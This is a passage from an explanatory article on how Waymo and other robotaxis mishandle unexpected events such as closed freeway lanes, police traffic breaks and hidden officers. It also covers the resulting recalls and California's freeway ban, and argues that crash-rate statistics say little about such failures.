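| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Closed freeway lanes |

In the Phoenix cases, detection failed because the cars did not recognise the closures. In the Bay Area cases, Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause is a failure of response. For example, a car that detects a hazard in its own lane might steer between two cones to avoid it. Waymo does not say how many of the seven cars had each problem, or what the other hazards were.

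Elliot Slade, a passenger who rode through a work zone in May, told CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. It eventually left the highway and drove into a residential area. The signs, lights and police are all familiar, and people can easily tell what they mean together.

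Waymo stopped freeway trips after the May events and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Its update was meant to help cars recognize work zones better and give them priority over other hazards. The update also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a work zone, so it no longer has to be sure before it responds. Waymo added better information about planned closures and more ways for remote workers to help a car that had entered one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

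Cars still entered closures in October and November, so these measures did not solve the problem. These entries do not show whether the cars had improved, because Waymo had meanwhile extended freeway service to Austin and enlarged its fleet, which gave its cars more chances to enter a closure.

Two incidents led California to act. On 5 November, three cars drove into a work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, highway patrol officers were weaving across Interstate 280 in San Francisco to create a traffic break. A Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers.

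Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, says his first traffic break confused him. He slowed down and stayed behind the police car because it was clear that an officer weaving with lights on did not want anyone to pass. A driver can therefore respond safely to a traffic break without knowing what it is. Press accounts describe only the Waymo car's movements, not the reasons for them. The car may not have recognized what the weaving meant, or it may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles and calculated that it had room to pass.

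On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways. The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones where people and equipment were present. The order remains in force until Waymo provides evidence that it has corrected the problems. The company suspended its freeway rides in every other market the same day but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

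Waymo replied that the work-zone incidents on Route 101 had involved no collisions or injuries. It filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed lanes on 19 November and announced the recall the next day. As an interim remedy, it kept the cars off freeways, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent one.

### An officer disappears from view

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, also covering 4,488 vehicles. It concerned junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision on 8 May 2026. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the car-news site AutoSpies, gives the most detailed account. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

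A Reuters report in The Straits Times confirms that the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car had therefore recognized the hand signal, but it stopped acting on it once it could no longer see the officer. It should have assumed that the officer was still there, just as it should with a pedestrian who disappears between two video frames.

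Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and completed it on 6 November. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson calls the two recalls standard steps in refining the technology as the company expands to more complex environments. Hogan expects such problems to continue. He asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if a diversion leads to a freeway it is not allowed to use, and thinks developers will have to solve these cases as they come up.

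### Cases from other companies

Other companies' cars have failed in similar ways. In May 2025, Amazon's driverless-taxi company Zoox recalled 270 vehicles because their software could wrongly predict another car's movement. The month before, an empty Zoox taxi in Las Vegas had collided with a car that approached from the side. The taxi had detected the car, but it based its response on a prediction that the driver would pull out ahead of the taxi. The driver instead stopped at the edge of the road.

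In August 2025, a taxi from the Chinese company Baidu fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board, who was unhurt. A detector that looks for objects on the road may miss a pit because there is no object to detect. Press reports did not specify what the taxi's sensors had registered.

Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio. The company claims that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since they started in Austin in mid-2025, although they have reportedly been in several collisions. The claim does not describe how the taxis responded to unexpected events. More of the cases involve Waymo, but it gives more than half a million rides a week, so its cars have more opportunities to fail in public. The higher number of cases therefore does not show that Waymo's cars handle unexpected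 events worse than its competitors' cars do.

### What the crash rates measure

Waymo answers its critics mainly with crash statistics. At the end of 2025, it claimed 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 91% fewer with serious injuries, according to BGR. By September 2026, Waymo had raised the second figure to 95%, Rivers reports.

The reinsurance company Swiss Re published a partly independent study with Waymo employees in 2024. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 9 insurance claims for property damage and 2 for injuries. Human drivers would have led to an expected 78 and 26 over the same distance. That is a 92% reduction in injury claims, but with only two claims, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere between roughly 72% and 99%. The data also predate Waymo's passenger service on freeways.

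The Los Angeles Times, working independently of Waymo, analysed incident data that NHTSA collects and found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo cars caused no injuries. That share doesn't measure how often the cars crash or how human drivers would have done on the same roads.

Even an accurate crash rate is a poor measure of how driverless cars handle unexpected events, because most crashes have ordinary causes. As an invented example, suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 2 of them caused by unexpected events. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet has 20 injury crashes, 10 of them caused by unexpected events. The fleet has 80% fewer crashes overall but five times as many from unexpected events. Nobody has published the real split between ordinary and unexpected causes.

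Many of the failures described here do not appear in crash statistics. No one was in the car that the creek swept away, the cars that blocked San Francisco's junctions were standing still, and Waymo reports no collisions from its closed-lane entries in October and November. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, which similarly found that Waymo's cars may reduce many of the risks that human drivers pose, but also disrupt emergency services and have had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. According to GSMinfo, the San Francisco mayor's office also believes that the cars work well in normal conditions and fail in unusual ones.

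Conversely, a collision does not prove that the car mishandled an event. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, records one injury. In a statement quoted in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, Waymo said the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph. At 6 mph, a car has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph. Waymo argues that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Investigators may still ask whether 17 mph was too fast for a street with children and poor visibility.

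### The missing count of successes

Judging how well a car handles unexpected events requires knowing how many it met. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. At half a million trips a week, the fleet made about 2.6 million trips in that period, which works out to one entry per 330,000 trips. Most trips probably did not go near a closed lane, though, and neither the share that used a freeway nor the share of those that met a closure is public. If a tenth of trips used a freeway, the cars mishandled about one closure in 330 if 1% of those trips met one, or one in 33 if only 0.1% did.

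The 7,000 dark signals are a rare published count of successes, and the figure comes from the company. Otherwise, the public learns of an event mostly because it went wrong and somebody filmed it, issued a citation or filed a recall. A car that recognises a traffic break and stays behind the police attracts no attention. Harmless failures that nobody notices also go unrecorded.

The recall filings also don't include the scores, thresholds or labels that the software computed. In the San Antonio case, Waymo states that the car detected potentially untraversable water, which is close to a "known unknown". For the work zones, it states only that some cars failed to recognise them. A car that drives between cones may have computed a high out-of-distribution score that the planner ignored, or a low one because cones and lanes are familiar. Fixing the first fault would mean changing how the planner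 responds, while fixing the second would require a different detector.
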